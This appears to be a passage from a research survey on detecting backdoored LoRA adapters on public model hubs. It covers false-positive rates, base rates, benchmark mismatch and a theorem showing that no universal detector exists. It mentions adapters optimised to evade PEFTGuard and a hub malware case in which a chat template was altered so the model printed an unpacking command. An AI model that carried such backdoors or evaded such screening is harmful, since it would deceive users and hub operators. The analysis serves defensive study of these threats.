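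## What the accuracies mean for screening a public hub

A hub operator needs to know what share of backdoored adapters a detector catches and what share of benign ones it flags. Almost every adapter on a public hub is probably benign, so the false-positive rate largely determines whether the flags are useful. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, complain that almost all developers of backdoor defences evaluate them only on backdoored models and never report this rate.

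The detectors for adapters have a better record, since their test sets include benign adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero on all three base models. Sun and colleagues report accuracy and AUC, which don't always reveal the false-positive rate. In PEFTGuard's weakest run on DoRA adapters, for example, a misplaced threshold caused five errors among 100 adapters, probably all of one kind. The false-positive rate was 10% if the misclassified adapters were all benign and zero if they were all backdoored. At the 10% rate, a hub with 10,000 benign adapters would have 1,000 false alarms.

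### What zero false alarms on 50 adapters can establish

The twenty-number spectral detector flagged none of the 50 benign test adapters for each base model. If its true false-positive rate is f, the chance of that result is (1 − f)⁵⁰. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)⁵⁰ = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

The result is therefore compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 5.8%. The same limit applies to every PADBench collection of 500 adapters on which PEFTGuard made no errors, because their test sets also contain 50 benign adapters. Repeating the test with a retrained classifier does little to lower this limit, since the benign adapters stay the same.

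More benign adapters would lower the limit, as long as the detector still flagged none of them:

| Benign adapters tested, none flagged | Upper limit on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 500 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

The second row covers the three spectral detectors together. They flagged none of 150 benign adapters, so their average false-positive rate is at most 2.0% with 95% confidence, though the rate for an individual detector could be higher.

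To show that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to run it on 2,995 benign adapters with no false alarms. With one false alarm, the number rises to about 4,740. A detector with a true rate of 0.05%, half the target, would still have only a 22% chance of passing the 2,995-adapter test.

Catching every backdoored adapter in a small test leaves similar uncertainty. A detector that catches 50 out of 50 could have a true detection rate as low as 94.2%, even for the two triggers tested.

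### How many flags would be right

Suppose a hub screens 10,000 adapters, of which 10 are backdoored, and the detector catches all 10. The number of false alarms then depends on how often it flags the other 9,990:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | about 580 | 1.7% |
| 1% | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 91% |

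In general, if a share p of adapters is backdoored and the detector catches a share t of those, the share of flags that are right is

pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

At least half of a detector's flags are correct only if its false-positive rate is no higher than about the share of adapters that are backdoored. With a 1% false-positive rate, about 99% of flags are correct in a test set that is half backdoored, but only 9% are correct on this imaginary hub.

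The example's assumption that the detector catches every backdoored adapter is optimistic. When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on one AG News attack and tested it on another, it probably caught about one backdoored adapter in seven. At that rate, the detector would catch one or two of the hub's 10 backdoored adapters, and with a 1% false-positive rate, only about 1.4% of the adapters it flagged would be backdoored.

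The threshold should also account for how rare backdoors are. When benign and poisoned scores overlap, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues choose the threshold that maximizes the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. This gives a percentage point of missed backdoors the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. On the hub above, one point of missed backdoors is a tenth of an adapter, while one point of false alarms is 100 adapters. The rule would therefore suit a hub only if missing a backdoor were about a thousand times as bad as a false alarm. That might be true for some hubs, but their operators should choose that weighting deliberately. Pitzalis and colleagues note that anyone using their detector would also have to calibrate its threshold without knowing how common attacks are.

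### Reviewing the flagged adapters

A detector whose flags are right 9% of the time can still be useful, because it reduces 10,000 adapters to 110, few enough for a hub to run slower tests on. In Bulut's study of LoRA adapters, a language model that read a summary of each adapter's outputs flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters and 1 of 48 benign ones. A second test with those error rates, run on the 110 flagged adapters, would flag about 8.5 of the 10 backdoored adapters and 2 of the 100 benign ones, so about 80% of the final flags would be right.

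However, one false alarm in 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%, which would lower the figure to 47%. The calculation also assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes, but a benign adapter with an odd training goal might look suspicious in both its weights and its outputs.

A real hub is much larger than this example. Kliukovkin cites a snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 1,560 benign adapters in a collection of that size, and one with a 5.8% rate would flag about 9,100.

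A lightweight detector would need only modest computing time. Pitzalis and colleagues extracted their spectral features for 850 training adapters in 26.8 minutes, or about two seconds each. At that speed, one machine could process the whole snapshot in three and a half days. People would probably need much longer to review the flagged adapters.

A hub could start by screening the most downloaded adapters. In Kliukovkin's census, the top tenth, about 700 adapters, received 51% of a month's downloads. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about seven false alarms among them. The hub would still need to screen new uploads, since an attacker's adapter may become popular later.

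### How common backdoored adapters are

The figure of 10 in 10,000 is only an illustration. There appears to be no published count of backdoored adapters on any hub, and producing one would require a reliable detector.

The nearest count is for a different threat, malware hidden in model files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-access program at the end of the model file. The attacker later changed the file's chat template, which formats each prompt, so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program.

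This is ordinary malware attached to a model file, and a scanner can look for it without interpreting the weights. The count therefore doesn't directly measure how common backdoors in weights are, and they could be more common or rarer. But if backdoored adapters were as rare as these five models, about one in 650,000, the snapshot of 156,438 repositories would probably contain none. Nearly every flag would then be a false alarm, even at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

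### Public adapters and benchmark adapters

The confidence limits above apply only to adapters like those in the tests. If public adapters differ from the test adapters in ways that affect the scores, the false-positive rate on a hub could be well above 5.8%.

| | PADBench | Adapters for the spectral detector | Public adapters in Kliukovkin's census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Mostly 256 | 16 | 93% have rank 8, 16, 32 or 64 |
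| Target modules | Mostly query and value | All four attention projections, in one layer | 75% change all seven matrices |
| Base models | Llama-2-7B for 70% of adapters, eight others | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma-2-2B | Seven Llama, Mistral and Qwen models |
| Training data | Five text and two image datasets | Eight datasets for benign calibration | Whatever the uploaders chose |

Rank is probably the smallest problem. PEFTGuard transferred well from rank 256 to lower ranks, and the spectral detector was trained on adapters with the median public rank. But ranks rise with model size. The census median is 64 for Qwen3-32B, so a detector tuned at rank 16 may need a new threshold for larger models.

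The base models hardly overlap. Kliukovkin's seven are the Instruct versions of three Llama models (3.1-8B, 3.2-3B and 3.3-70B), version 0.3 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and three Qwen3 models (8B, 32B and 30B-A3B). None is in PADBench, and only Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has a spectral detector. Since classifiers and thresholds generally have to be refitted for each base model, a hub would have to train labelled adapters for the other six before it could screen anything. (Kliukovkin chose these models because they are widely used, so the census doesn't show how many public adapters are for older models such as Llama-2-7B.)

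Both detectors would receive only some of the updates in most public adapters, because the target modules don't match. Either detector could still produce a score, but nobody has measured how often it would be wrong.

Differences in training data are the hardest to measure, because uploaders don't have to describe their data. If the detectors respond partly to the training recipe, they would wrongly flag harmless adapters with unusual data or settings, and a hub may have many of those.

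A low effective rank isn't by itself a sign of a backdoor, because ordinary public adapters evidently tend to have one too. In a small audit, *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) used random-matrix tests to estimate how many directions stand out from noise in each of 684 updates from 26 public adapters in six model families. The number was usually far below the adapter's stated rank. This is a concern for the spectral detector, which started from a guess that backdoors concentrate an update in few directions. However, the detector measures concentration differently, so the audit doesn't predict how many public adapters it would flag.

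### Files that don't fit the format

Some public adapters would need special handling before a detector could score them. Of the 8,530 repositories that Kliukovkin listed, 207 restricted access and 1,246 had no configuration file in the expected place, together 17% of the total. A hub can access its own restricted files, but it would still need a rule for uploads whose rank and target modules it can't read automatically.

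*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* describes similar problems with public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. The researchers wanted to combine adapters, so they excluded those whose rank or scaling factor varied between modules, and those that also trained parts of the vocabulary. They also excluded adapters whose matrices had the wrong shape for the stated base model, and others with abnormally large or undefined values. These and other exclusions left 958 adapters.

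Researchers can leave adapters that don't fit the detector's format out of a benchmark, but a hub that exempted them from screening would give attackers an easy way to avoid detection. If the hub flagged all of them instead, its false-positive rate would rise. Benchmark results reflect neither problem, because every adapter in a benchmark fits the format.

### No test on real hub adapters

No published study appears to have run a trained weight-based backdoor detector on adapters that strangers uploaded to a hub. Sun et al., Puertolas Merenciano et al. and Pitzalis et al. all present hub screening as the purpose of their work, but they report results only for adapters that researchers made.

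Such a run would be informative even without labels. Suppose a detector flagged 3% of a large sample of public adapters. Unless backdoors are far more common than anyone has suggested, nearly all of those flags would be false alarms, so the false-positive rate would be close to 3%. The reviewers could then look for what the flagged adapters have in common.

Kliukovkin has already released a list of 7,051 adapters that could be used for this test. If the adapters were independent, a detector that flagged none of them would have a false-positive rate below about 0.04%. They aren't independent, because ten uploaders contributed 32% of the sample and Kliukovkin did not remove duplicates or successive checkpoints from the same training run. One uploader with unusual training settings could cause hundreds of false alarms, or none, so a careful tester would count uploaders as well as adapters.

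To measure a classifier's detection rate on a public hub, a tester could train backdoored adapters with the ranks, target modules and data typical of the hub, and mix them into a sample of public adapters. Running the classifier on public adapters alone would not give this rate, because nobody knows which of them have backdoors.

### Attackers who know about the detector

All the figures so far are for attackers who make no effort to avoid detection. Sun and colleagues describe PEFTGuard as robust, but adapters optimised against a copy of it sometimes evaded detection with the backdoor largely intact. Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested their detectors against such attacks.

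For a hub, this mostly affects the detection rate. A classifier could plausibly catch 10 out of 10 backdoored adapters from careless attackers, but the published tests give no reason to expect the same result against attackers who prepare for the screening. An adapter that isn't flagged could therefore still be backdoored.

### What the impossibility theorem implies

Pichler and colleagues also examine whether any single method could detect every backdoor. In their model, clean training examples come from a distribution P₀. A coin toss decides whether an attacker interferes, and if one does, each example has a probability γ of coming from a different distribution, P_b. The detector receives the trained weights and some extra clean examples, and predicts whether an attacker interfered. Its risk is its probability of error, so guessing has a risk of 1/2.

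A universal detector would need a risk of at most α for every pair of distributions in a broad class. Pichler and colleagues include all pairs whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. When β is small, poisoned examples as a group differ greatly from clean ones, which should make detection easier.

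For the theorem, they give the detector more help than a hub would have. It sees the N training examples themselves and knows P₀ exactly, and the only thing it doesn't know is P_b. Even then, if there are infinitely many possible training examples, every detector has some clean distribution and some attack on which it does no better than guessing. If the number of possible examples is finite, |X|, then a risk of α requires

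N ≥ (log 2α)/2 + √[(log 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) · log(1/(2α))]

The limit also applies to detectors that see only the weights. If one of them could beat it, someone with the training data could beat it too, by training a model on the data and applying that detector to the model's weights.

An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all |X| possibilities, and the attacker draws poisoned ones from a secret random half of them, so that β is 0.5. Since every poisoned example could also have been a clean one, a detector that doesn't know the secret half can only check whether examples repeat slightly too often, and repeats are rare until N approaches the square root of |X|. With a million possible examples and a permitted risk of 5%, the formula gives a minimum of 1,072 training examples. For texts of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the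 minimum is more than 10¹¹².

Therefore, no classifier trained on adapters can detect every backdoor, however many attacks its developers include, and a hub that relies on one cannot promise to catch them all. An attacker who trains adapters can also change more than the data, which does not make a universal guarantee any easier.

The theorem guarantees that a bad case exists for each detector, but that case may involve a strange clean distribution and an attack nobody would carry out. It therefore does not imply that PEFTGuard or the spectral detectors fail on the attacks people actually use. It also provides no false-positive rate for any real collection of adapters. Pichler and colleagues state that their result is compatible with successful detection in specific settings, and conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker.

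Classifiers trained on backdoored adapters do this through their training examples. The theorem can't show how often backdoors on a hub resemble those examples, but tests on public adapters and new attacks could.
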